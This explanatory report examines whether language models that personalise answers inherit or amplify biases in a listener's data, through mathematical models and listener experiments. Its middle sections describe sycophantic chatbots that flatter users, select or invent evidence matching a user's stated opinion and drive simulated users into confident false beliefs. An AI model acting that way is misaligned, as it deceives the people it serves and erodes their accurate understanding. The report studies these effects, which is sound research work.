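# Whether language models that adapt to each listener amplify the biases in that listener's data

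## The question and the terms it needs

A language model can explain the same thing differently to different readers. A chatbot may use an equation to explain Newton's second law to a physics student, but talk about pushing a toy car when explaining it to a small child. Adaptation means changing the content or wording of an answer to suit its recipient. It is usually called personalisation when the recipient is a user of the system. The speaker is the model that writes, the listener is the person or program it writes for, and the default output is the text the speaker produces with no information about the listener.

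Adaptation generally makes answers more useful, but a speaker that moves towards its listener may also move towards the listener's biases. Takmaz and colleagues (2023) raised this possibility in the ethics statement of *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, writing that adapting to a listener "could exacerbate possible biases" if that listener's training set "happens to include more bias". They added that "adaptation to underrepresented user groups could be beneficial".

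They tested neither half. Their speaker described pictures to artificial listeners, each trained on one subject such as food or vehicles, and succeeded when the listener picked the right picture. They did not measure bias in the descriptions, and they left adaptation to age group or sociocultural background for future work.

The two sentences are a sensible conjecture, but they leave a lot open. The baseline for "more" bias is unstated, though it is presumably the speaker's own data. "Exacerbate" could mean worse than the speaker's default output or worse than the listener's data, which are quite different charges. The two halves also aren't really opposites. The first is about prejudice or slant in the text, the second is about people whom current systems serve badly, and one system could do both things to the same user.

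In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) trained a captioning model to write for one listener model and not for another, and noted that the captioning model might pick up unintended biases from the listener. They suggested adding biased listeners to the training and penalising the captioning model whenever those listeners understood it. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) noted that a model personalised to a human user could confirm what that user already believes, but could also work better for people whose dialects or languages current models neglect.

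### What counts as a listener, and as its data

The 2023 claim concerns a listener that is itself a model. Its training data are a definite collection, and a researcher with access can count how often the engineers in it are men. Takmaz and colleagues built their listeners from scratch to control what each one learned, but few listeners have training data that are known this well. Singh and colleagues used the same ready-made model for both of their listeners and cropped, blurred or removed the colour from the pictures that one of them received, so the two differed in visual input but not in training data.

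A person has no training set. The nearest equivalent is whatever the system holds about them. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, sort this material into profile details, past dialogues, the user's own writing, and records such as ratings. In their notation a personalised model chooses

y = argmax P(y | q, C_u),

the most probable answer y given the question q and the user's data C_u. Empty C_u and the formula gives the default output.

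For a ChatGPT user, C_u can now be large. OpenAI introduced "saved memories" in April 2024, which depended on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) reports that since April 2025 a background process has drawn on past chats to build a picture of the user. The 2026 version must handle hundreds of millions of users and histories spanning several years.

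Such a record is a poor sample of a person. It holds what happened to come up, often in a summary written by software. A log of past dialogues also contains the speaker's answers, so part of "the listener's data" is the speaker's own earlier output. Kirk and colleagues describe a related problem in recommender systems, where people rate only the items that the system shows them.

The listener can also be a scoring model, usually called a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Developers then train the speaker to score well. This listener's data are the ratings, so the speaker adapts to the raters, no matter who is using it. The raters may be very different from the eventual users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. More than 13,000 volunteers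 contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset for this kind of training; 89.1% of them identified as male, and their median age was 26. A similar dataset from Peking University relied on 28 annotators.

### How systems adapt

The simplest method is to put a description of the user into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A long history won't fit, so many systems store it and use a retriever to add only the records that seem relevant to each question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems that keep a memory across sessions. A question about immigration tends to bring up whatever the user said about immigration before, so the retrieved records may be more biased than the whole history.

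Other methods intervene while the speaker is writing. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) groups these together as methods that adjust the choice of words and leave the model's parameters, its learned numerical settings, alone. Takmaz and colleagues worked this way. Their speaker has a simulator, a component that has learned to predict how a given listener will react to an utterance, and the simulator's errors push the speaker to revise its plan. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, used a dial instead. Their method has the model score each possible next word twice, once with the information about the user and once without, and then combines the two:

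adjusted score = (1 + λ) × (score with context) − λ × (score without context).

At λ = −1 the user's information has no influence. At λ = 0 the model behaves as if the information were simply in the prompt, and above zero the formula exaggerates the information's effect.

A developer can also train the speaker on the user's own text. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) notes that retraining every parameter takes too many resources to be practical, because each user needs a complete copy of the model. Developers can instead add a small module, less than 1% of the model's size, and train only that.

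Optimising for a listener's approval works differently because there is no text to copy. The speaker tries different responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. In the game that Singh and colleagues designed, the speaker gained a point if the first listener found the picture and lost one if the second did. Optimising for approval may not give the speaker a fixed target, as copying does. If a slightly slanted answer scores better than a balanced one, and a very slanted answer better still, training will keep pushing the speaker towards more slanted answers.

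Something similar happens with harmless habits of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares sample answers from the models Gemma 2 and Llama 3 before and after training on a scoring model's preferences. After training, the answers were longer and had more bold text and more paragraph breaks.

### Three kinds of skew

"Bias" is a loose word. "Skew" is more neutral and means a measurable lean in data or output. Different kinds of skew behave differently when a model adapts to a listener.

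A stereotyped association ties a group to a role or trait, as when text about engineers nearly always uses "he". A one-sided belief is a slant on a question of fact or opinion. If a user's past chats all attacked a vaccine and the model started to write as though the attacks were sound, that would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user even when that makes the model's answers less accurate or balanced. Uneven quality of service means the system works worse for some groups than for others. Ziems and colleagues report that models do worse with non-standard dialects on tasks from translation to question answering. They trace such gaps largely to training data that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

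A listener's data can contain skewed associations and beliefs, which the model can pick up when it adapts. Poor quality of service, however, usually comes from the model's default behavior. A message in a minority dialect isn't slanted, but the model has seen too few like it, and adapting to the user is the remedy suggested by the hopeful half of the 2023 claim. The same user may also be the one with the vaccine chats, in which case adaptation could make the answers both clearer and more slanted.

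A skew isn't automatically a fault, either. A vegetarian's history is heavily skewed against steak, and a good meal plan should follow it. Before a skew can count as harm, someone has to decide what the neutral point is, which is an even split in some cases and the facts in others.

### Inheritance and amplification

In an invented example, 70% of the engineers in a listener's data are men, compared with 60% in the speaker's default output and a neutral point of 50%. After the speaker adapts, 68% of the engineers in its output are men. The output is now 8 points more skewed than the default but 2 points less skewed than the listener's data, so the speaker has not amplified the listener's skew. This report calls that inheritance, which means the adapted output carries the listener's skew at the same size or smaller.

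If the adapted output reaches 80%, it is worse than the default and 10 points beyond the listener's data, which is amplification. The term also applies when the listener changes, for instance when a person ends up more one-sided than their history was.

If the listener's data instead stand at 55%, adapting can lower the speaker's output from 60% to, say, 57%, which reduces the skew. Whether adapting increases or reduces it depends on which is more skewed, the listener's data or the speaker's default. On this reading, the worrying half of the 2023 claim requires only that the speaker inherit the bias in the listener's data, while amplification is a stronger claim that needs separate evidence.

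Turning up the steering dial, λ, can easily turn adaptation into amplification. Suppose we measure skew by a single choice between "he" and "she", and "he" accounts for 70% of those choices in the listener's data. The model gives "he" a probability of 60% by default and 68% when the listener's data are in the prompt. If we treat the scores in the formula from He and colleagues as logarithms of probabilities, the probability of "he" rises to 75% at λ = 1 and 81% at λ = 2, both above the 70% in the listener's data.

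The notion of amplification as a measurable quantity comes from work on image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to label who is doing what in photographs. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the model's labels for cooking. The average rise across all activities was smaller, at 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall and colleagues found that early in training, a model can even weaken a bias if the group is harder to recognise than the thing the model has to classify.

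The baseline matters a great deal. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, subtracted the data's distance from an even split from the output's distance:

amplification = |output − 50| − |data − 50|.

In the invented case, amplification is −2 points when the output is at 68% and +10 points when it is at 80%. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers first estimated an average amplification of 12.57 points across 62 occupations. But captions in the training data often mention gender, especially when it is unexpected ("female mechanic"), while the test prompts never did. When the researchers compared the output only with captions that resembled the prompts and left gender out, the figure fell to 4.35 points. The equivalent mistake for a personalised system is to compare an answer about politics with everything the user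 has typed, when the retriever passed on only the political remarks.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that studies typically find language models exaggerating the biases in their training data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) likewise concludes that most of the demographic bias it found in a model for medical text came from the model and not from its data. These results bear only indirectly on whether adaptation amplifies a listener's biases, because they compare a model with its own training data. Adaptation involves a second dataset, the listener's, and a model could exaggerate the biases in its own data while reducing those in the listener's.

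The terms are not settled. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses "inheritance" for the bias that models pick up from biased synthetic text, even where the resulting salary gap widens with model size. A low amplification score also does not show that a model is fair, since preserving a bias may be undesirable too, as Seshadri and colleagues note in a footnote.

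### Stereotypes about the listener

Some of the bias in adapted answers comes from the model's assumptions about people like the listener rather than from the listener's data. He and colleagues asked a model to explain Newton's second law and gave it a single fact about the user, a D- in elementary school science. As they increased the influence of that fact, the answers became more encouraging and began to include emojis. The grade doesn't indicate that the user likes emojis, so the model must have supplied that association.

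Kirk and colleagues call this risk "related but distinct" from the reinforcement of a listener's own biases. Their example is a system that built profiles of people's values and took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the person values benevolence. Both problems can produce the same slanted answer, but they require different evidence. If an answer changes when the only new information is the listener's gender or age, the skew came from the model. To show that it came from the listener's data, a researcher has to vary that data while holding the stated identity fixed.

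## Mathematical models of adapting to a skewed listener

In the Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, a speaker chooses what to say based on how a particular listener would interpret each possible remark. Cognitive scientists use the model to explain human conversation, but it also offers a simple explanation of how a listener's skew can carry over into what a speaker says.

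Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, start from a listener who takes every utterance literally. The speaker imagines that listener's reaction to each utterance and picks accordingly:

P(u | w) ∝ exp(α × [log L(w | u) − C(u)])

Here w is the meaning the speaker wants to get across, u is a possible utterance, L(w | u) is the probability that the listener arrives at w after hearing u, and C(u) is the cost of saying u, such as its length. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to": the speaker computes the right-hand side for every available utterance and scales the results so that they add up to one. When all utterances cost the same, the formula shrinks to

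P(u | w) ∝ L(w | u)^α.

In their example, the listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say only one word. If the speaker means the blue circle, the listener will pick it every time after hearing "circle" and half the time after hearing "blue". With α set to 1, the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue". Raising α strengthens that preference until the speaker says "circle" almost every time.

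### How a lean grows with the exponent

In an invented example of a skewed listener, the speaker's task is to get a listener model to pick out the photograph of a woman who is a doctor. The listener was trained on captions that mostly called women in hospitals nurses, so "the nurse" leads it to the right photograph 70% of the time and "the doctor" only 30%. The two phrases take equal effort to say, so the speaker chooses each in proportion to its success rate raised to the power α. At α = 1 it says "the nurse" 70% of the time. At α = 2 the weights are 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09, so it says "the nurse" about 84% of the time. That share rises to 97% at α = 4 and falls to 60% at α = 0.5.

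The speaker calls a doctor a nurse because that word leads the listener to identify the right person. This couldn't happen in the textbook version of the model, where the literal listener never connects an utterance with something it is false of. A listener trained on skewed captions lacks that safeguard because it learned what "nurse" covers entirely from those captions. The speaker in this example does well by the measure of success that Takmaz and colleagues used.

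At α = 1, the speaker uses each phrase in proportion to the listener's success rate with it, so the split need not match any percentage in the listener's data. If the two phrases had worked 90% and 60% of the time, the speaker would have used them 60% and 40% of the time.

Real speakers also have habits of their own. Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, combine a language model's default with an imagined listener who guesses what quality the writer is aiming for:

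P(next word) ∝ (default probability of the word) × L(intended quality | text including the word)^α

Because the model multiplies the speaker's default odds by the listener's odds, a speaker and a listener who lean the same way can produce amplification without an exponent above 1. Suppose the speaker in the hospital example says "the nurse" 60% of the time by default. Multiplying odds of 60 to 40 by the listener's odds of 70 to 30 gives 78% at α = 1, which is above the listener's 70%. With a default of 40%, the result is 61%.

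To make text less harmful, Wang and Demberg used an imagined listener that judged whether a text was polite or toxic. With values of the exponent α between 15 and 25, they cut the average rate of six kinds of toxic content in GPT-2 large's output from 22.2% to 8.8%. A high exponent amplifies whatever the imagined listener responds to, good or bad. Wang and Demberg also found that adding layers of reasoning, in which the speaker imagines a listener who imagines a speaker, has much the same effect as raising α.

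Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, analyzed what happens when such mutual reasoning continues indefinitely. They used a simple game with equally likely meanings, no costs, and as many utterances as meanings, in which every utterance fits every meaning at least slightly. When α is below 1, the best joint solution is uninformative because the words no longer depend on the meaning. When α is above 1, each meaning gets its own word, so a slight preference can become a fixed usage. They also fitted the standard model to people's guesses in an online reference game, and α = 0.9 with a single round of reasoning matched best. In that one small task, people were much closer to proportional choice than to always taking the best option.

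### Choosing the best option and sampling in proportion

At every word, a language model can either take the most probable continuation or sample one according to the probabilities. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the difference with photographs of women in health care that give no clue whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. The training data contain twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that minimizes errors labels every woman a nurse, which turns a two-thirds majority into 100%. A classifier that samples its labels chooses "nurse" two-thirds of the time, which preserves the skew in the data.

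However, sampling is right only 56% of the time (4/9 + 1/9), whereas always saying "nurse" is right 67% of the time. Developers who reward only accuracy will therefore tend to get the version that amplifies the skew.

Recommender systems have the same problem. The Netflix researcher Harald Steck imagined a user who watches 70% romance and 30% action films. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) explains that an algorithm that picks the films with the highest expected value fills the whole list with romance. Steck proposed calibrating the list to match the 70/30 mix in the user's history. The 2023 paper adds that if the user will watch only one film from the list, the most useful list in this example also has that mix. A tenth romance adds little to the nine already there, while an action film covers the evenings when the user wants action. A chatbot that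 gives a single answer can't offer a mix.

Calibrated recommendations reflect the mix of a user's past interests, including any skew in it. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) points out that calibration can reduce variety for a user whose past interests all lay in one genre.

Taori and Hashimoto's main concern was what happens when a model's output becomes its later training data. In each round of their model, people add m new examples, the current model labels another k, and the developers retrain on everything so far. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's output is never more than some small amount δ more or less biased than the data it learned from. They proved that the bias can then never drift further from the original human data than

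δ × (m + k) / m,

however many rounds follow. A rough argument shows where the fraction comes from. In the long run the model supplies a share s = k/(m + k) of the data, so the data carry s times the model's excess bias e, and training adds δ. Solving e = s × e + δ gives e = δ/(1 − s), which is the bound. If the model supplies 80% of the new data and δ is one percentage point, the bias can drift by five points and no more.

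Their experiments mostly followed the theory. In a set of pictures where half showed dogs, the share of "dog" labels rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Bias grew much more for gender labels. For photographs of female-leaning activities, about 70% of the labels in the data were female, but the first model labeled 90% female. The bound gives no useful limit when the error is that large, and the female share reached 97% after 16 rounds. Labels for male-leaning activities became more male at the same time.

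For text, Taori and Hashimoto retrained a small GPT-2 model on its own sentence completions. They compared nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable words, with beam search, which looks for the single most probable continuation. They used quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, an increase that exceeded the predicted bound. Toxicity fell with beam search, from 23% in the data to 14.5% in the first model's output and 11.5% in the last model's, because toxic completions were the minority and beam search favours the most probable text. Choosing the most probable text therefore favours whatever is already common, which doesn't always make output worse in the ordinary sense.

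A stored chat log has a similar structure, since it mixes the chatbot's words with the user's. The theorem would then suggest that a small error stays small as long as the user keeps contributing a fair share of the text. But the proof assumes that the model never affects the questions or how people would answer them. That may be reasonable for photo tags, but it is a poor assumption about someone who reads the model's answers and thinks about them.

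*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes chains in which each learner studies samples produced by the one before, with no fresh human data. If the learners are Bayesian, meaning that they revise their beliefs exactly according to probability theory, the chain settles on their prior, the assumptions they started with, and the skew in the first batch of data disappears. The paper cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

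### Surer individuals, unmoved average

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a Bayesian user who learns from a chatbot's answers. She has seen some data d₀ and holds a belief p(h | d₀) in each possible explanation h. She picks one explanation, h*, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore her guess and draw its next example from the world, while a sycophantic chatbot draws it from p(d | h*), the distribution of examples expected if her guess were right.

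The user doesn't know this. She treats the new example d₁ as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ_h′ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

To find her average belief after the exchange, weight each possible result by the chance that its example turns up. That chance depends on which guess she voiced and what the chatbot drew from it:

Σ_h* p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀)

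This is the denominator of Bayes' rule with h* written in place of h′. The two cancel, and what remains is

Σ_d₁ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀),

because the probabilities of all possible examples under a given h add up to one. Her average belief is exactly what it was before. The reason is fairly intuitive: the chatbot supplies examples at the very rates her own beliefs led her to expect, so on average she has nothing to learn from them.

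Each user's belief can shift toward her initial guess even when the average belief across users stays the same. For example, a user may think a coin is equally likely to land heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. If she guesses "mostly heads", the chatbot reports heads with probability 80%, without anyone tossing the coin. A report of heads raises her belief in "mostly heads" from 50% to 80%, and a report of tails lowers it to 20%. On average, users who guessed "mostly heads" therefore end the round with a 68% belief in "mostly heads", and users who guessed "mostly tails" end with 32%. The average across both groups is still 50%.

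After many rounds, nearly everyone is close to certain, with half on each side. If the users had begun at 70% for "mostly heads", about 70% of them would end up convinced of it. In this report's terms, the group inherits its starting mix of opinion, while each member's lean is amplified. That amplification would not show up in a survey that tracked only the group's average.

With an impartial chatbot, by contrast, the examples come from the world. Each example d adds log p(d | h) to the score of explanation h, so the explanation that best predicts the world ends up with the highest score.

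Batista and Griffiths stress that their user does not want to be proved right. Her only mistake is to believe that the examples come from the world. Their accompanying experiment with people found that confidence also rose with an ordinary chatbot. The derivation requires the chatbot to draw its examples in proportion to their probability under the guess. The cancellation would fail if the chatbot instead picked the most flattering example available.

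### A simulated conversation

The chatbot in Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, does pick the most flattering example. The conversation concerns a fact H with two possible values, such as "vaccines are dangerous" (H = 0) and "vaccines are safe" (H = 1). The truth is H = 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
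2. The chatbot privately collects two data points, which might be news headlines about vaccines.
3. The chatbot reports one data point. With probability π it acts as a sycophant and reports whatever will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

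A data point supports "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous, so each report changes the user's odds by a factor of only 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she needs 12 more reports on one side than on the other to become 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood.

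With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and kept climbing, reaching one half at π = 1. At that point the chatbot's reports no longer depend on the facts, and which side the user becomes certain of depends on the opinion she happened to voice first.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of unreliability, they also simulated a chatbot that made up random reports. It misled some users, but the sycophantic chatbot misled significantly more at every value of π above zero. Unlike random errors, which push in both directions, the sycophantic chatbot's errors favor the user's view.

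A user who is fully convinced of the falsehood voices it every time. At π = 0.1, 46% of the reports she gets support it (10% from flattery, plus 40% of the remaining 90%). Most reports still point to the truth, but mild sycophancy weakens the correction, so more users reach 99% confidence in the falsehood through a run of bad luck. With these settings, a convinced user hears more support for the falsehood than against it only when π exceeds about 17%, and the belief can then sustain itself.

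Always picking the most flattering report can also raise a user's average belief in a falsehood she already leans toward, while sampling does not. Take a user who is 60% sure of the falsehood and a chatbot with π = 1. With probability 60% she voices the falsehood and her belief in it rises to 69%. Otherwise she voices the truth and her belief in the falsehood drops to 50%. Her average belief rises to 61.5%. If the chatbot instead sampled its report from her stated opinion, as in Batista and Griffiths' model, the average would stay at 60%. This matches the doctor-and-nurse result, with a person's opinion in place of a label.

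### Two remedies and why they only partly work

One of the two remedies Chandra and colleagues tried was to stop the chatbot from inventing anything, so that a sycophantic reply had to be whichever true data point suited the user best. This lowered the rate of confident false belief, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

The chatbot's choice of which facts to show explains why. When vaccines are safe, a single data point suggests danger 40% of the time. With two to choose from, the chatbot has at least one such data point 64% of the time. A worried user therefore sees true but alarming data more often than the 60% she would expect if vaccines really were dangerous. The tipping point for a convinced user does improve, rising from about 17% sycophancy to about 42%. More data points to choose from would lower it again, since a chatbot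 with a large store of facts can nearly always find one that fits the user's belief.

The other remedy is to warn the user. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one is sycophantic (π), so she has to estimate π and H together from the same conversation. Her rate of confident false belief was much lower in all cases. It was still significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and fell again from 0.6 upwards.

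The listener can detect a heavy flatterer because its reports track her remarks too closely. She then discounts them and her belief stays near 50%, so she avoids the falsehood but learns nothing. A moderate flatterer is informative often enough to be worth listening to, but she can't tell which of its reports are honest. Chandra and colleagues compare this with a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge understands the strategy.

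With both remedies, a truthful chatbot and an informed user, the rate stayed below that of uninformed users but still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. Against informed users, the truthful sycophant was more effective than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth is harder to detect statistically than invention.

### Users who discount, check or drift back

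Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that users already know how sycophantic chatbots usually are. Such users discount the flattery and use the information that remains, so the usual amount of sycophancy has no effect on how far apart their choices end up. Sycophancy does harm when it exceeds what users are accustomed to, or when users are naive about it.

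The disagreement with Chandra and colleagues arises from different assumptions about what the user knows. Conlon and Schwardmann's user knows the chatbot's bias and can correct for it, as a shopper can subtract two kilos from the reading of a scale known to read two kilos heavy. Chandra's informed user has to work out the bias while relying on the chatbot's answers. Discounting also requires that the answer still varies with the truth, and at π = 1 it does not. Conlon and Schwardmann's assumption probably suits everyday advice from a familiar chatbot better than it suits a new model or an update that changes the chatbot's manner overnight.

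In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) ask why a speaker would lean towards the listener's view when nobody rewards agreement. In their model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on the user's topic as it does in the advertisements. A reliable source relies less on what everyone already believes, so its answers tend to be bolder. To make a less reliable chatbot look reliable, the company should therefore have it exaggerate, moving its answers away from what the user expects. This holds even if the user checks every answer.

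The direction can reverse if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. An unreliable chatbot does worse when it is checked, so it does better by staying close to what the user already thinks. The user's uneven checking therefore creates the sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi define a sycophantic answer as one that lies closer to the user's prior belief than the chatbot's own estimate does. Such an answer corrects the user too little, which doesn't by itself amplify the user's bias, but it does amplify it if the user then counts the answer as new support for the belief, as in Batista and Griffiths' model.

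Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a tendency to return to one's ordinary view between exchanges. They track H, here the logarithm of the user's odds in favour of the falsehood, with zero meaning undecided. The feedback strength a is the product of how much the chatbot echoes and how much the user enjoys flattery. For a user with no initial tilt either way,

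dH/dt = a × H − 2r × sinh(H),

where r measures the pull back towards the middle. Near zero, sinh(H) is almost the same as H, so the right-hand side is roughly (a − 2r) × H. If a is below 2r, a small lean fades. Above 2r it grows until the pull catches up. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, it stops at a belief of about 83%.

Because a is a product, either party can break the loop. An echoing chatbot has no effect on a user who is indifferent to flattery. Strong outside evidence can also bring a misled user back, but evidence the chatbot selects to suit the user adds to the feedback. Ghosh and colleagues chose a linear response for mathematical convenience and did not estimate their parameters from people, so the existence of a threshold is more informative than its exact position. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model has no such pull towards the middle and keeps every piece of evidence at full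 weight for all 100 rounds, which helps explain how even mild flattery can do lasting damage in their simulations.

### What the predictions depend on

Speakers are expected to inherit a listener's bias without amplifying it when they match the listener's data in proportion, add no bias of their own in the same direction, and their answers are not later treated as new evidence. Amplification requires at least one of these conditions to fail. The speaker may favour the best-received option, its own bias may multiply the listener's, or the user may mistake answers that reflect their own data for independent confirmation. The models predict neither inheritance nor amplification when the speaker draws its evidence from the world regardless of who is asking, when users correctly discount a familiar slant, or when the feedback is too weak to overcome the pull back towards the middle.

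These conditions are harder for the speaker to meet than they look, because training for approval is closer to choosing the best option than to sampling in proportion. But most chatbots also draw on a lot of material unrelated to the user, so the pure echo at π = 1 describes none of them.

The assumptions about users make them harder to mislead than real people in some ways and easier in others. Bayesian users make no errors of reasoning, so Chandra and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. But real people at least sometimes talk to others, look things up or leave the conversation, and the simulated user can do none of these. She also voices her less favoured opinion fairly often, which gives a flattering chatbot a chance to argue the other side. A user who always voiced the view she thought likelier would be locked into it after the first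 answer from a fully sycophantic chatbot.

Real conversations provide some evidence of this feedback. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to chat logs from users with delusional beliefs and found that models in which the user and chatbot influence each other explained the messages better than models in which only the user influences the chatbot. Because these users all had delusional beliefs, the logs cannot show how often an ordinary user enters such a loop.

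None of the belief models includes the user's gender, dialect or age. They describe how a one-sided belief can grow, and the speech model describes how a stereotyped word can spread. All of these models leave out uneven quality of service, because they assume that the chatbot understands every user equally well.

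## Experiments in which the listener is another model

When the listener is a model, researchers can choose its training data and see how the speaker responds. This is the easiest setting for testing whether a speaker picks up a listener's biases, but few experiments have done so. Most experiments with model listeners measured only whether the listener understood. Nearly all of those that measured social bias used a scoring model as the listener.

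### The experiment behind the 2023 warning

Takmaz and colleagues gave their warning in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*. They used PhotoBook, a collection of written chats in which two people describe their private sets of photographs to each other to find out which ones they share. They sorted more than 40,000 of these descriptions into five domains with as little common vocabulary as possible: appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles.

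The speaker was trained on all five domains, and each of the five listeners was trained on only one. In each round, a listener receives a description and six similar pictures and must pick the picture the speaker means. Random guessing is right 16.67% of the time. Given descriptions written by people, the listeners were right 83% of the time in their own domain and 19% of the time elsewhere. They did poorly elsewhere because any word missing from a listener's training data was replaced with the same blank placeholder.

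Each listener also had its own simulator, which the speaker uses in a loop:

1. The speaker converts the pictures into a list of numbers, its starting state, and generates a description from it.
2. The simulator predicts which picture this listener would pick.
3. If the prediction is the right picture, the speaker sends the description.
4. If not, the program works out how each number in the starting state contributed to the error, shifts the numbers to reduce it, and has the speaker try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

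Nothing carries over to the next description. The program also uses the same random seed for every attempt, so any new wording comes from the shifted numbers and not from chance.

| Setting | Correct picks, familiar domain | Correct picks, unfamiliar domains |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 52.30% | 19.06% |
| Simulator of a listener that knows all five domains | 65.09% | 19.11% |
| Simulator of this particular listener | 71.77% | 26.74% |

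Takmaz and colleagues found that simulating a generic listener made descriptions clearer in the familiar domain but not in unfamiliar ones. Simulating the actual listener did help in unfamiliar domains, though nearly three in four descriptions still failed. When they let the speaker keep trying until the listener itself picked correctly, success in unfamiliar domains reached 35% to 39%, although more attempts also gave the listener more chances to guess correctly by luck.

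The loop searches for descriptions that satisfy the simulator, and on unfamiliar pictures the simulators mispredicted the listener about 27% of the time. A speaker could therefore adapt to a distorted version of its listener. Any resulting skew would come from the simulator's mistakes and not from the listener's data, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between those two sources.

### Pink donuts

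To find out what the loop changes, Takmaz and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the starting state. Before adaptation, the probes always identified the picture's domain but did no better than chance at identifying which listener the description was for. As the loop ran, the picture's domain became harder to read, while the listener's domain became almost perfectly readable after only three steps.

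They describe this as the listener's domain replacing the picture's, which may be slightly too strong. They trained a new probe for the listener's domain at every step but kept using the probe from before adaptation for the picture's domain, so some of the apparent fading could mean that the state stores the same information in a different form. The wording of the descriptions also suggests that the picture's domain was not fully replaced, because the speaker used more words specific to both domains over successive steps. However, the descriptions that worked contained fewer words from the picture's domain than those that failed.

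One photograph shows a pink food truck. The person who described it mentioned the truck and a lady in a white shirt, and the speaker's default description also included a truck. For the listener trained only on food, the speaker produced "pink donuts". The picture does contain donuts, so the description isn't false, but a reader wouldn't picture a truck on a street from it. The listener's narrow data shifted the description from the truck to the donuts. Other descriptions were garbled, such as "must bookshelves in the salad?" for the listener trained only on indoor scenes.

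A social skew could spread in the same way. An adapted model might call a woman doctor "the nurse", much as it used "donuts" for a food truck. But Takmaz and colleagues did not measure social bias or count gendered words, and they recommended checking PhotoBook for offensive language but did not do so themselves. They also did not report how often adaptation dropped the main subject of a picture, so the donuts example illustrates the risk but not its frequency. A direct test would compare two listeners that differ only in how skewed their data are.

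### Whether the listeners with the least data gained most

Part of the 2023 claim was that adaptation could help underrepresented users. The paper's appendix allows a rough check of this, because the five listeners had very different amounts of data. Each gain below is the listener's success with adapted descriptions minus its success with default ones.

| Listener's domain | Descriptions in the dataset | Gain on unfamiliar pictures | Gain on familiar pictures |
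|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 4,310 | 8.4 points | 17.1 points |
| Food | 5,682 | 8.0 points | 22.6 points |
| Vehicles | 7,234 | 7.8 points | 21.7 points |
| Indoor | 12,088 | 8.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Outdoor | 16,427 | 7.7 points | 20.2 points |

There is no sign that listeners with less data gained more. On unfamiliar pictures, the gains were nearly equal, and a listener with plenty of data had the largest. On familiar pictures, the appliances listener, which had the least data, gained less than three of the other four.

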